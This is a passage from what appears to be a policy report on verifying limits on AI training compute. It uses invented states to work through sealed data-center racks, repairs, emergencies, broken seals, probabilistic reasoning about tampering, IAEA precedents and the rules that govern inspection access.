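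Faults in accelerators and their memory account for 214 of the 678 interruptions at Meta, which scales to about 2,400 a year at A's site. If A kept the working half of every module, it would collect about 33 racks' worth of accelerators in a year, enough to finish a forbidden run in 49 days. B must therefore track removed chips as carefully as installed ones.

The simplest solution is to keep the board on A's site in a locker that both sides have sealed. A's technicians would first remove any storage drives and destroy them while B's inspector watched. At plants that make nuclear fuel, operators hold items for an agreed period, normally one to three working days, so that IAEA inspectors can check them. Boards would have to stay in the locker longer, until both sides had counted the accelerators and either destroyed them or sent them for joint examination. A might lose a warranty refund if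 it could not return the board to the manufacturer.

### Inspectors on site, idle spares or a joint facility

B could station inspectors at the site permanently. If each opening took one inspector two hours, 4,100 openings a year would take about 1,025 person-days, more than twice the 450 person-days of inspection that a large plutonium plant may have to accept each year. Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes about five people, and B would probably need two on duty because failures don't occur at even intervals. At an assumed $300,000 each, ten inspectors would cost $3 million a year.

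Repairs would then wait hours instead of days, though short waits waste little computing if the rest of the rack can keep working. A one-day wait for every repair would reduce A's computing by about 0.06 percent if only the faulty server were off, but by 1.1 percent if the whole rack had to stop.

The IAEA's experience with permanent presence is discouraging. At one group of sites, inspectors had to watch every transfer of spent fuel to dry storage. When the transfer equipment broke down, they either went back to the office or waited on standby, sometimes for weeks. The IAEA replaced their constant presence with cameras, remote monitoring, mailbox reports and unannounced visits. This also let the operator start transfers without waiting for inspectors. B could use the same methods when fans and power supplies are replaced, but it could not tell from camera footage what is inside a replacement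 accelerator.

A could instead leave failed servers switched off and repair them in batches. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing more accelerators than the work needs, so that an enclosure can lose a few and still function. The table shows the effect of batching at 4,100 failures a year, assuming an accelerator-hour is worth $2.

| Time between repair rounds | Rack openings a year | Average computing lost | Value lost a year |
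|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3,470 | 0.9% | $12 million |
| Three months | 2,560 | 2.8% | $35 million |
| Six months | 1,740 | 5.5% | $69 million |
| One year | 980 | 10.6% | $133 million |

Operators already tolerate losses of this size. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) describes a cluster of 2,880 accelerators in which an average of 3.8 percent of servers were faulty at any time, and Lablup kept three of its cluster's 63 servers as spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) projected from 2022–2024 data that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to handle failures, costing over $1 million a month in its example.

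How well spare capacity works also depends on how the accelerators are connected. Petrie and Aarne expect it to work better in racks like the NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in a grid like Google's, where one dead chip disrupts the routes around it. Google has partly solved this with optical switches that route around failures, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). B would still need evidence that a server declared dead was really off, and Harack and colleagues suggest that the surrounding hardware might provide it.

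On these assumptions, resident inspectors cost far less than idle servers. A might still choose the idle servers to keep foreign officials out of its most sensitive building for most of the year.

The third option is a hardware verification facility, a secure workshop that both states have checked and run together. Harack and colleagues propose it for equipment that neither side would trust if the other had tested it alone. Engineers from both states would examine replacement hardware together before it went to the site under seal. The inspector would then only have to confirm the replacement's seal and identity, which would shorten each opening but not reduce the number of failures.

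If each board spent two weeks travelling and under examination, about 160 would be away at any time. A could cover this with spares equal to about 0.9 percent of its servers. The delay would matter much more for a sealed shipping container that had to return to the facility whole. A container with four racks would have a failure about every 22 days, so if it went back for two weeks each time, it would be away nearly 40 percent of the time. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that containers carry extra capacity and keep working with some parts broken.

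For a fixed site, monthly repair rounds using spare parts that the parties have examined together seem a sensible start. A few inspectors should stay within a few hours of the site in case a monitor fails, because until they arrive, the racks it covers must either stop or run unobserved.

### Fires, leaks and the emergency exception

Suppose coolant starts leaking inside a rack at 02:10, when none of B's inspectors is on site. A's technicians must be free to cut the seal. A rule that required them to wait for an inspector would be broken in the first dangerous emergency, because no government would let its staff come to harm to protect a seal.

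Good design can make such openings rare. If the circuit breakers and coolant valves are outside the enclosure, technicians can isolate a rack without opening the enclosure. Only two of the 678 interruptions at Meta came from server cooling. Scaled to A's site, that would be about 22 a year. Liquid-cooled racks may have a different fault rate, and few cooling faults are emergencies, but B would have good reason to ask questions if A reported 200 leaks a year.

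A and B could adapt a reporting rule from the IAEA's model agreement. A state must send the agency a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident leads it to believe that more than an agreed amount of nuclear material is or may be missing. It must also report if containment has unexpectedly changed so much that someone could remove material without authorisation. The state must therefore report even if it does not yet know whether anything is missing. The agency may make a special inspection to verify the report.

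For AI racks, the duty to report should apply whenever an unplanned gap would let someone reach a chip, a monitor or an internal cable. "Without delay" also needs a specific time limit, since all 1,000 racks could finish a forbidden run in 39 hours. One hour would be reasonable, and A could send the first report before it knew the cause.

The IAEA and the state put the detailed rules for each nuclear plant in a facility attachment, which is generally not public. A and B would need their own attachment to specify who may cut a seal in an emergency. For unannounced IAEA inspections at some plants, a representative on site can act for the state's safeguards authority until the authority's official arrives, and the IAEA runs field trials to check that inspectors can get in on time. A could similarly name a duty officer for each shift, and both states could rehearse an emergency opening.

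The duty officer would open only the affected racks and keep every cut seal and removed part. Once the danger had passed, the officer would leave the racks switched off until B had examined them as if they were new and recorded a fresh baseline. This last condition matters most because it would prevent A from using a false emergency to start computing on altered racks straight away.

A could still abuse the exception to gain a few unsupervised hours. It might stage a small leak and open 100 racks, or use smoke damage to explain seals it had broken weeks earlier. It might also remove working boards and list them as burnt.

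To limit this, B needs a record that A cannot write afterwards. Leak, smoke and temperature sensors, cameras and electronic seals could all store their data in sealed, battery-powered memory. B could then compare the times. If a seal opened at 01:40 and the leak sensor first detected liquid at 02:10, the leak cannot explain the opening. The record should also show which racks the leak could have reached, and B should be able to inspect the whole hall afterwards, including racks that A says it did not touch. Any seal break that A never reported, or that the record does not explain, needs a separate inquiry.

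A severe fire could destroy both the racks and the record. If 20 racks burned beyond recognition, B could examine the debris but might never know whether A had removed some of their 1,440 accelerators before the fire. The agreement could subtract any missing accelerators from the number A may own, so that A could not replace them until it had accounted for them.

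## A seal found broken: accident, anomaly or violation

Suppose B's inspector checks 23 racks and finds the wire of one seal hanging loose. A has filed no repair request for that rack and reported no emergency. A technician may have caught the wire with a trolley, the factory may have made a weak seal, or someone may have taken out accelerators. The inspector doesn't yet know which, so the report should not imply a cause.

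### Five different findings

| Finding | Meaning | Example at a rack |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged seal | The device no longer shows that the closure stayed shut | A trolley has torn the wire |
| Inconclusive check | The inspector cannot tell whether the seal is intact | Dust has blurred the photograph |
| Anomaly | An observation conflicts with A's declarations and nobody has explained it | The wire is cut, but A's log shows no opening |
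| Lost continuity of knowledge | B cannot account for some period since it last verified the rack | The seal and the camera both failed for a week |
| Non-compliance | The body entitled to decide has found A in breach | That body finds that A removed accelerators |

Continuity can survive a damaged seal if a second seal or a camera covered the same door. It can also be lost while every seal is intact, if nobody can visit the seals and read them. An inconclusive check may need only a second photograph, but B should not record it as a pass in the meantime.

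The IAEA sorts these cases in stages. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a "safeguards implementation issue" as anything that needs clarification or follow-up. Staff then assess whether the issue is a possible anomaly, based on how much it affects the agency's ability to draw a conclusion about the state. Possible anomalies include evidence of tampering with the agency's seals or cameras and questions that follow-up has failed to resolve. The glossary defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. An inspector cannot establish non-compliance from a loose seal wire alone, and a political body makes the formal finding.

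### Measuring the material again

A state must tell the IAEA by the fastest means available if a seal or camera has failed or may have to be disturbed, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Examples in the IAEA's glossary include seals broken by accident or in an emergency. According to the glossary, an anomaly in seals or surveillance does not necessarily mean that material is missing. Inspectors verify the material itself to find out whether it is.

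When nuclear inspectors find a broken seal, they count the containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and, if necessary, send samples to a laboratory. They can isolate, or "freeze", material until they have measured it. If a store should hold 80 kilograms of plutonium and does, nobody has diverted it, whatever happened to the seal. The inspectors then attach new seals, and the record starts again from the new measurement.

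Nuclear work also leaves particles that IAEA inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with clean cloth. Analysing them can reveal past activities as well as current ones. A week-long forbidden training run leaves no such particles on a rack and does not change its weight or the chips it contains.

When material is hard to remeasure, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures to reduce the need for remeasurement. Sealed racks are also hard to remeasure, so B should have two independent ways of watching each important enclosure from the start, rather than adding the second after the first has failed.

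### What B can still find out about a rack

B can re-verify the hardware with the same checks as after a repair, which may show that the rack is sound today.

B may also worry that the rack now holds part of a secret model. In the low-trust design's optional test for this, an auditor fills the rack's memory and drives with incompressible random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. If the rack returns them all, it has no room left for a hidden file. The test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of racks and hours for the drives. To rule out the rack fetching answers from another machine, the auditor has to disconnect it or time its replies. No such test can detect a copy that someone has already carried out of the building.

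The rack's past work is the hardest thing to verify. If a network tap outside the opened enclosure kept running, the two sides can still check A's account of that work against the tap's hashes and rerun a sample of it.

This works only while A still has the data behind the hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially when no discrepancies appear. But if B checks a passive seal every few weeks, A may have deleted the data before anyone sees the cut wire. A should keep the data until after B's next check of the seal, and a broken seal should automatically halt deletion.

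Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data users send to a model for one month costs about 0.01 percent as much as processing it, so six months would cost roughly 0.1 percent. Privacy is a bigger problem than expense, since the data may include medical records or state secrets. One remedy they propose is that the inspecting side picks hashes at random, without seeing the contents, and the host stores only the matching data.

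If the tap was inside the opened enclosure, its record for that period is suspect, and it may be impossible to recover what happened. B can still work out the most that A could have done. In the invented data center, a forbidden run of 10^25 operations takes about 1,600 rack-days, where one rack-day is one rack working for a day.

| Gap | Unaccounted computing | Share of a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
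| One rack, open for 6 hours by its electronic seal | 0.25 rack-days | 0.02% |
| One rack, metal seal last checked 90 days ago | 90 rack-days | 5.6% |
| A tap covering 100 racks, unreliable for 10 days | 1,000 rack-days | 62% |

B could keep a running total of the gaps and assume, for planning purposes, that A had used all of it for a single forbidden run. The first gap, kept small by the electronic seal's timestamp, would then hardly matter, but the third would justify an urgent response.

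An independent power meter could lower the ceiling by showing that the rack was switched off for part of the gap. If the rack was running, the meter could not rule out a violation, because even detailed power readings do not yet reliably identify the kind of work a rack is doing, according to Harack and colleagues. The ceiling also depends on B finding any altered hardware before the rack restarts, because a cable left hidden in the rack would extend the gap past the restart.

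### How far one broken seal should change B's estimate

When B cannot reconstruct what happened, it has to judge how likely tampering is. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A tampers with the site in any given quarter. In quarters without tampering, B finds an unexplained broken seal 30 percent of the time, because wires snag and batteries fail. Tampering leaves a broken seal 90 percent of the time, and an accident may still break one when it doesn't, so B finds an unexplained broken seal in 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 93 percent of quarters with tampering. All these numbers are illustrative.

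In 1,000 such quarters, 50 would include tampering, and 46.5 of those would produce a broken seal. The other 950 would produce 285 broken seals by accident. The probability of tampering, given an unexplained broken seal, is therefore

46.5 ÷ (46.5 + 285) = about 14 percent.

The seal nearly triples B's suspicion, but if B accused A each time, about six accusations in seven would be false.

Now suppose B also finds a gap in a camera's recording, which is 50 times as likely in a quarter with tampering as in one without (for example, 50 percent against 1 percent). The two signs are easiest to combine as odds. The odds of tampering start at 5 to 95, or 0.053. The seal multiplies them by 0.93/0.30 = 3.1, which gives 0.163, and the camera gap multiplies them by 50, which gives 8.2, or a probability of about 89 percent.

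This last step assumes that the two signs are independent given the cause, so among quarters without tampering, those with a broken seal must be no more likely than the rest to have a camera gap. A power failure violates this assumption because it can both stop a camera and make an electronic seal record a false opening. It also brings electricians into the hall, and their ladders and tools could break a seal by accident. B would then be treating one event as two independent pieces of evidence.

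In the extreme case, every innocent camera gap comes with a broken seal. Both signs then appear together in 1 percent of innocent quarters instead of 0.3 percent, and the probability of tampering falls from 89 percent to 71 percent. The result also depends heavily on B's first estimate.

| Initial probability of tampering | After the broken seal | After the camera gap, signs independent | After the camera gap, strongest common cause |
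|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 61% | 32% |
| 5% | 14% | 89% | 71% |
| 20% | 44% | 97% | 92% |

A friend of A and a friend of B could therefore both reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether A had probably cheated. More evidence, rather than a recheck of the arithmetic, would bring their views closer.

If B knows that the power failed, it should not multiply by 50. That figure applies to ordinary quarters, and in a blackout the camera would probably have stopped whether or not anyone was tampering. The camera gap then adds almost nothing, and B's estimate returns to about 14 percent, or lower if the blackout also explains the broken seal. However, A may have caused the blackout. If blackouts were three times as common in quarters with tampering, the blackout would raise the estimate from 14 percent to about 33 percent. B would learn more by finding out why the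 power failed than by studying the blank recording.

### Four breaks in the nuclear record

In January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume enrichment research, which it had suspended under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany. Its staff then removed IAEA seals at Natanz and other sites while inspectors watched, so there was no question about who had broken the seals or when. The dispute was about whether Iran, which regarded the suspension as voluntary, was entitled to resume the work. The IAEA's board had already found Iran non-compliant in 2005 over earlier concealment, and in February 2006 it voted to report the country to the UN Security Council.

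North Korea also broke seals openly in December 2002. It first asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from the nuclear plants at Yongbyon, which North Korea had frozen under a 1994 agreement with the United States. It then cut seals and disabled cameras itself, expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA knew that the seals had covered about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing plutonium, but could no longer monitor them. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

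The events at Karaj in 2021 were much less clear. The IAEA had cameras in a workshop there that made parts for enrichment centrifuges. Since February, Iran had kept the recordings and not let the agency see them. In June saboteurs attacked the workshop, and Iran blamed Israel. In September Iran showed inspectors the four cameras. One was badly damaged, and another was wrecked and missing its storage unit. The attack could explain the damage but not where the recording had gone. After months of argument, the IAEA installed new cameras in December.

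Karaj is the closest of these cases to a sealed rack because its cameras were there to record production. The new cameras could record future work, but could not show how many centrifuge parts the workshop had made during the gap. To establish that, the IAEA would have needed the missing record or a full account of every part. A full account would be even harder to produce for a sealed rack, because computation leaves less to count than manufacturing does.

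The largest gap began in June 2025. An IAEA report reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) gives the sequence. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the strikes began and decided at the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

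War therefore caused the first break in the record, and Iran then prolonged the gap. Its president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, its foreign minister agreed inspection procedures with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, and Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November. In the meantime the agency had regained access to some undamaged facilities but to none of the damaged ones. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the agency also asked for a special report on the location and condition of the material.

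In November 2026, inspectors still could not verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Iran or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to a restricted IAEA report dated 13 November and described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At 60 percent enrichment, the highly enriched uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity for a bomb. Inspectors had worked at Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks of June 2025. A second war began in February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had recently been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant.

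At one site, inspectors had not yet established any continuity of knowledge. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* reports that about 17 months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. A rack that B has never examined would present the same problem, because a new seal would only preserve whatever condition the rack was already in.

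The IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, which, as Tabnak points out, is weaker than saying that Iran had diverted any. But delay can itself be a breach. In a mid-2026 report, covered in Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*, the IAEA called verification of the uranium "long overdue" and described the lack of access as a matter of compliance with the safeguards agreement. In September its board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance.

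| Case | What the IAEA knew | What it could not establish | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2006 | Who removed the seals, where and when | Little about the removal itself | Report to the Security Council within a month |
| North Korea, 2002 | Who removed the seals and what they had covered | What happened to the fuel afterwards | Expulsion, treaty withdrawal and a report to the Security Council within two months |
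| Karaj, 2021 | An attack had damaged cameras | Where one recording was and what the workshop had made | New cameras after about six months |
| Iran since June 2025 | The declared stock before the attacks | The location and state of the uranium | Partial access, then a referral after 15 months |

The cases of open removal reached the Security Council quickly. At Karaj, where the cause was disputed, the two sides took about six months to restore the cameras, and the IAEA's board passed no resolution on Iran that year. Four cases with very different politics cannot prove a rule. But under the invented AI agreement, a violator with 100 racks could finish about 11 forbidden runs during a six-month dispute.

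The recent Iranian case also shows why the duty to restore the record should not depend on who broke it. Other states bombed Iran's plants, but the IAEA still needed to know where the uranium was. If a saboteur cuts A's seals, A may be innocent, but B knows no more about the racks than if A had cut them. The agreement should require A to report the break and admit inspectors in either case. The parties can determine who was at fault after the inspectors have examined the racks.

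### A ladder of responses

Baker and colleagues set out five increasingly serious responses to ambiguous evidence, none of which has been tested in an AI agreement. At A's data center, they would work roughly as follows.

1. B asks for clarification. A explains who was near the rack and supplies its access log, and a standing commission of experts from both sides could discuss the answer in private.
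2. B opens a focused investigation of the part of the site in doubt. It might check every rack in the row instead of a random few, or interview the technicians on that shift. This costs B time and disrupts A's work, which gives A a reason to avoid careless damage.
3. B makes more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. With A's cooperation, the compliance tests release more detail. More people then examine A's declarations, starting with A's own employees and ending, if necessary, with B's inspectors reading A's code.
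4. B demands a precautionary pause. In an extreme case, A switches off some or all of its computing while the investigation continues.
5. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that A cannot build a serious violation out of many small, doubtful incidents.

As a first step, A should switch off the affected rack as soon as anyone finds the broken seal. If an accelerator-hour is worth $2, as in the repair example, stopping one rack costs about $3,500 a day, and stopping the whole site costs about $3.5 million a day. A would therefore lose little by stopping one rack, and B would know that the number of unaccounted rack-days had stopped growing. Pausing the whole site belongs much higher on the ladder, for cases such as the failure of a monitor that covers hundreds of racks.

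The pause gives only limited protection. It shows that no violation is continuing on the declared racks, but A might have moved the unfinished model to a hidden site. If B can trigger a pause by damaging a seal, B can also use it to harm A.

Every step therefore needs a deadline. A might have 24 hours to answer the first question, and B might then have three days to inspect, clear the rack or state in writing what remains unexplained. Without these limits, a 16-day run could finish before A answered, or a rack could stay switched off because nobody in B's government wanted to sign its release.

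A has the most to lose in the third step, because letting B read its code could irreversibly expose secrets worth far more than the rack. A should be able to offer another test to settle the same question, such as rerunning the disputed work in the closed evaluation room. B should accept that test if it would distinguish the innocent explanation from a violation.

### Finding out who or what caused it

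A broken seal wire looks much the same whatever the cause, so investigators need other evidence. A's government may have ordered the opening, or a company may have done it without telling the government. A technician may have broken the seal by accident and not reported it. An outsider may have broken it to wreck the agreement, or B may have damaged it to get a closer look at A's racks.

The time of the opening is again the most useful clue, since investigators can compare it with door records, staff rosters and network logs. Harack and colleagues suggest surrounding the hardware with overlapping sensors, including visible and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. With the right design, these could detect interference without revealing what the chips compute.

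Checks on past computations also produce false alarms. If the two sides rerun a piece of work and get a different answer, A may have lied about the original work, but the answer can also differ when A was honest. Computers round most numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Some models also send an input to different parts of the network depending on which other inputs arrived with it.

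Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exactly repeating a trained model's answers to queries, and think fairly simple methods can remove all of them. The host would record the random starting values, rerun whole batches instead of single inputs, and use whole-number arithmetic with agreed rules for rounding and for numbers too large to store. It would then be much harder to blame a disagreement on arithmetic.

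The last obstacle is hardware error, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Baker and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found up to about one such error per billion device-hours and a 2015 study that found up to about 30. At those rates, 72,000 devices would have between one and 19 errors a year. The number at A's site could be much higher, because each accelerator contains many memory chips. But a random error should disappear when the two sides repeat the calculation, while a false claim about the original work should fail again. A mismatch that survives several repetitions on different machines deserves a focused investigation.

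The low-trust design calls for trials before deployment to learn which faults are common and what causes them. These trials would replace guesses, like the 30 percent in the probability example, with measured rates. B should also run trials in which its own staff secretly open some test enclosures, to test the 93 percent figure.

### Deliberate ambiguity

A host that wanted to cheat could start by making broken seals common. Suppose A lets trolleys, careless cleaners and badly fitted doors damage so many seals that an unexplained break appears in 90 percent of quarters without tampering and 99 percent of quarters with it. If B initially put the probability of tampering at 5 percent, a broken seal would raise it to only 5.5 percent. B would have lost the use of its seals even if A had not opened any rack improperly.

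The agreement therefore needs an allowance for unexplained breaks. If accidents happen independently at the rate in the original example, A can expect about 1.4 a year. An honest host would have five or more in only about 1.5 percent of years, so a fifth break in a year could trigger a focused investigation and repairs to the doors at A's expense. The allowance should cover the whole site and carry no presumption of guilt, and the parties should be able to lower it as the equipment improves.

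B can also exploit faults. One risk identified in the low-trust design is that a device from the inspecting side could fail on purpose, with each failure passing one bit of secret information to its makers. The proposed safeguard is an agreed fault rate, above which either side may become suspicious. A would therefore need to count failures of B's monitors as carefully as B counts broken seals.

Partial penalties can discourage repeated incidents, but they work badly when evidence is weak. Suppose A would lose *L* if its tampering were proven and gain *G* if it went undetected. If the penalty were 14 percent of *L* for each quarter with an unexplained broken seal, A would incur it in 30 percent of quarters while honest and in 93 percent while tampering. Tampering would raise A's expected penalty by only about 9 percent of *L*, so *L* would have to be more than 11 times *G* for the penalty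 to deter tampering.

If A instead paid half of *L* only when a broken seal and a camera gap appeared together, it would pay in 0.3 percent of honest quarters and 46.5 percent of quarters with tampering, assuming the two signs are independent. *L* would then need to be only about 4.3 times *G*. Looking for a second, independent sign therefore serves B better than fining A for each cut wire. If the two signs could share a cause, B should wait for a third before imposing the penalty.

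### When an enclosure loses contact

An electronic seal or monitor can also stop reporting. The IAEA regularly collects "state of health" data from its equipment so that it can notice a failure or tampering early enough to act. Its remote systems also keep an internal recording as a backup. A data center could use both methods to tell whether only the network link failed or the record itself has a gap.

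Suppose each monitor sends B a signed, numbered message every minute and stores a copy inside the sealed enclosure. If the network fails for an hour, the monitor keeps recording. When the link returns, B receives the stored messages and checks that no number is missing. If the record is complete, B can treat the silence as a communications fault and does not need to inspect the site. If messages are missing, or the link does not return within an agreed time, the affected racks switch off and B re-inspects them before they restart.

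The time limit should depend on how much computing capacity is unmonitored. If B will accept missing 1 percent of a forbidden run, it can tolerate about 16 rack-days of unmonitored computing.

| Racks out of contact | Time to reach 16 rack-days |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 minutes |
| 100 | 3.9 hours |
| 10 | 1.6 days |
| 1 | 16 days |

These limits account only for computing that A might hide. Someone could open a door and add a cable in a few minutes, so a gap in the stored record should trigger an inspection even if it is much shorter than the limit. Sixteen days is also too long to leave a rack unwatched if it contains a monitor for other racks. For that rack, B should use the limit for the whole group that the monitor covers.

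If re-inspection is automatic, B does not have to accuse A of anything, and officials cannot use an approaching summit as a reason to ignore a rack that has stopped reporting. But some visits will regularly be wasted. If each of 1,000 enclosures lost part of its stored record once in 20 years, B would make about 50 unscheduled inspections a year. The equipment would therefore have to be very reliable before both sides could accept the rule.

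A regional power failure could affect every rack at once. B could not examine 1,000 racks in a day, but it could inspect all the monitors and a random sample of the racks, as on a routine visit. The racks could restart in groups as the inspectors finished, beginning with those whose batteries had preserved a complete record.

B could also falsely claim that the messages never arrived and demand entry to the hall. To protect A against this, A should receive a copy of every signed message as it leaves the building, and a relay in state C could record each message's arrival. If the relay recorded the messages, the fault lies on B's side, and A's racks can keep running.

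## An inspection delayed or refused

B can re-inspect a silent rack only if A lets B's inspectors in. Wasil and colleagues classify data center inspections as a method that needs the approval of the state under suspicion. An agreement cannot change that, but it can set out in advance which reasons for keeping inspectors out are acceptable, how long each one can justify a delay, and what B may conclude once that time has run out.

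### Five ways to keep inspectors out

A may lawfully refuse an inspection outright only if B's request goes beyond the agreement, such as a demand to search the chief engineer's home. Any other outright refusal is a breach, whatever the inspection would have found. It does not prove that A has altered a rack, because a state may also refuse out of pride or to hide something unrelated.

A host that delays an inspection accepts the visit but not its timing. Host A may delay until the agreement's deadline, or longer if the hall is unsafe to enter, for example because it is full of smoke. Any other delay past the deadline counts against A. B can treat even a shorter delay as suspicious if A's conduct contradicts its stated reason, for example if A's own technicians are working in a hall that A calls too dangerous for visitors.

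A host may also reject particular inspectors. Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, the agency proposes each inspector by name, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. The state can object then or later, and the agreement does not require it to give a reason. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else. Only repeated refusals that would impede inspections go to the agency's board. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which left out Americans.

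For sealed racks, the skills of the inspectors A rejects matter more than how many it rejects. If B had 40 inspectors and only six could recognise an altered network board, A could reject those six and leave B with 34 who would miss it. A reasonable rule would let A reject a tenth of the list each year without giving reasons, but would not let it reduce any speciality below an agreed minimum or reject anyone after B had announced a visit.

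Managed access lets inspectors in but allows the host to cover equipment or close off a room to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of settling the concern. Limiting access therefore starts to count against the host when it offers no alternative.

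Suspension stops every inspection while the host claims that the agreement still exists. General treaty law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, and some treaties have their own suspension clause. Otherwise the lawful option is withdrawal, which usually requires notice (three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty). B can infer little about any particular rack from a suspension, because it covers altered and untouched racks alike. But B should treat the whole site's computing as unaccounted for from the day the suspension begins.

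The duty to offer a substitute matters so much because B learns far more from A's answer to a reasonable alternative than from A's first refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rack has been altered. Hosts ask to limit access in 40 percent of cases where the rack is untouched, because they have ordinary secrets, and in 80 percent of cases where it has been altered. A request for limits then raises B's estimate only to about 10 percent. Among hosts that ask for limits, suppose 2 percent of those with untouched racks and 60 percent of those with altered racks then reject every substitute. If A does that, B's estimate rises to about 76 percent.

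### Who may ask, and who can stop it

In an ordinary inspection, the IAEA's inspectors may go only to agreed points in declared plants. For anything more, the model agreement provides for special inspections. Only the agency can ask for one, either to check a special report from the state or because the state's information is inadequate for the agency to do its job. The agency and the state must consult "forthwith", but the text sets no deadline for admitting inspectors, and extra access needs the state's agreement. If the state does not agree, the board can decide that action is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act without delay, even while a dispute procedure is running.

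The Iran deal set a limit of 24 days for resolving a request for access. If the IAEA had concerns about an undeclared location, it first asked Iran for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy it, the agency could request access in writing, with reasons, and Iran could propose other ways to resolve the matter. The two sides had 14 days from the request for access to reach an arrangement. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's members had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. The first exchange of questions had no deadline, so the whole process could take longer than 24 days.

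Iran sat on the Joint Commission but had no veto over access disputes. *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required either consensus or five votes to decide them, with no quorum. The commission had eight members, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the four remaining Western members needed Russia or China to join them to reach five votes. The commission's oversight of access requests was to last 15 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

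The Chemical Weapons Convention has the fastest rules on paper. Its *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The executive council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused take no part in that decision. On a council of 41, the inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote against it.

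Under the treaty to ban all nuclear explosions, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an on-site inspection needs the approval of the treaty's council. Any member state may request one, using data from the treaty's sensor network or its own lawfully gathered intelligence. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the council must decide within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote in favour, so 22 can block an inspection by not voting. Once an inspection starts, the inspectors report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them.

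| | Who may ask | Deadline | Vote | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | None fixed | Board can demand urgent action | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| Iran deal, undeclared sites | The IAEA | 24 days from the access request | Consensus or five of eight to settle a dispute | No publicly known use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | Access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country | Three-quarters of the council to stop it | None |
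| Test-ban treaty | Any member | Team in the country within six days of the request | 30 votes to start, a majority to stop later | None |

The last row is empty because the test-ban treaty never entered into force, and Baker judged in 2023 that it was not on track to do so. The chemical weapons row is harder to excuse, because that convention has been in force since 1997 and the United States has accused other members of violations without ever requesting a challenge inspection. Some officials and analysts have worried that the power to request these inspections would stop deterring violations if it went unused.

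A request under these rules is a public accusation, which may be why governments avoid making one. A and B could reduce the embarrassment by requiring each side to demand at least one unscheduled inspection a year, whether or not it suspected anything. They should also copy the chemical weapons rule for approving inspections. If A and B could not vote on their own dispute, C would be the only voter, and the inspectors would set off unless C objected within hours. The test-ban rule would instead make B wait for C's approval, so a slow or frightened C would protect A from inspection.

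### What a delay lets the host do

Even the chemical weapons rules are slow for computing. The host learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team lands. At a declared plant, the host then has up to 24 hours to bring the team to the perimeter, and the briefing before entry may take another three. With the minimum notice, the host can therefore have 39 hours before the team enters, which is as long as A's 1,000 racks need for a forbidden run. At an undeclared site, the limit is 120 hours.

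| Delay | 20 racks | 100 racks | 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 hours (chemical weapons, declared plant) | 0.02 runs | 0.10 runs | 1.0 run |
| 5 days (chemical weapons, other places) | 0.06 runs | 0.31 runs | 3.1 runs |
| 6 days (test ban, arrival in the country) | 0.07 runs | 0.37 runs | 3.7 runs |
| 24 days (Iran deal) | 0.30 runs | 1.5 runs | 15 runs |

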